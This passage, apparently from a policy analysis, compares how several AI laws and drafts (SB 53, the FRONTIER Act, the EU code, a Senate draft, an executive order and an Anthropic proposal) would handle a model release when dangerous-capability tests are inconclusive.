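| Senate draft (no text, talks stalled) | Developers: they took reasonable steps. The government's burden is undecided | Undecided | On request; blocking would come before release | Undecided |

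These differences are clearest when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one of the largest developers wants to release a model, but its tests don't show whether the model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. The executive order would not delay the release, and its benchmark covers hacking, not biology. Under SB 53, the developer could publish its inconclusive results and release the model if its own framework allowed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier might call the safeguards inadequate, but the Secretary could not suspend the model just because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's draft would require the government to take the same inconclusive evidence to a judge.

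The developer would have to wait only under the European code, because an uncertain result may fall outside the safety margin. The developer would still decide how wide that margin should be.

The EU code and the FRONTIER Act's verification system call for evidence that risk is acceptably low, the Senate draft calls for reasonable care, and SB 53 mainly calls for honest disclosure. A company that poorly understands its model could satisfy SB 53 today by saying so in its published assessment. None of these laws and drafts requires a developer to prove that its model is aligned, so the objection that such proof is impossible does not apply to any of them.
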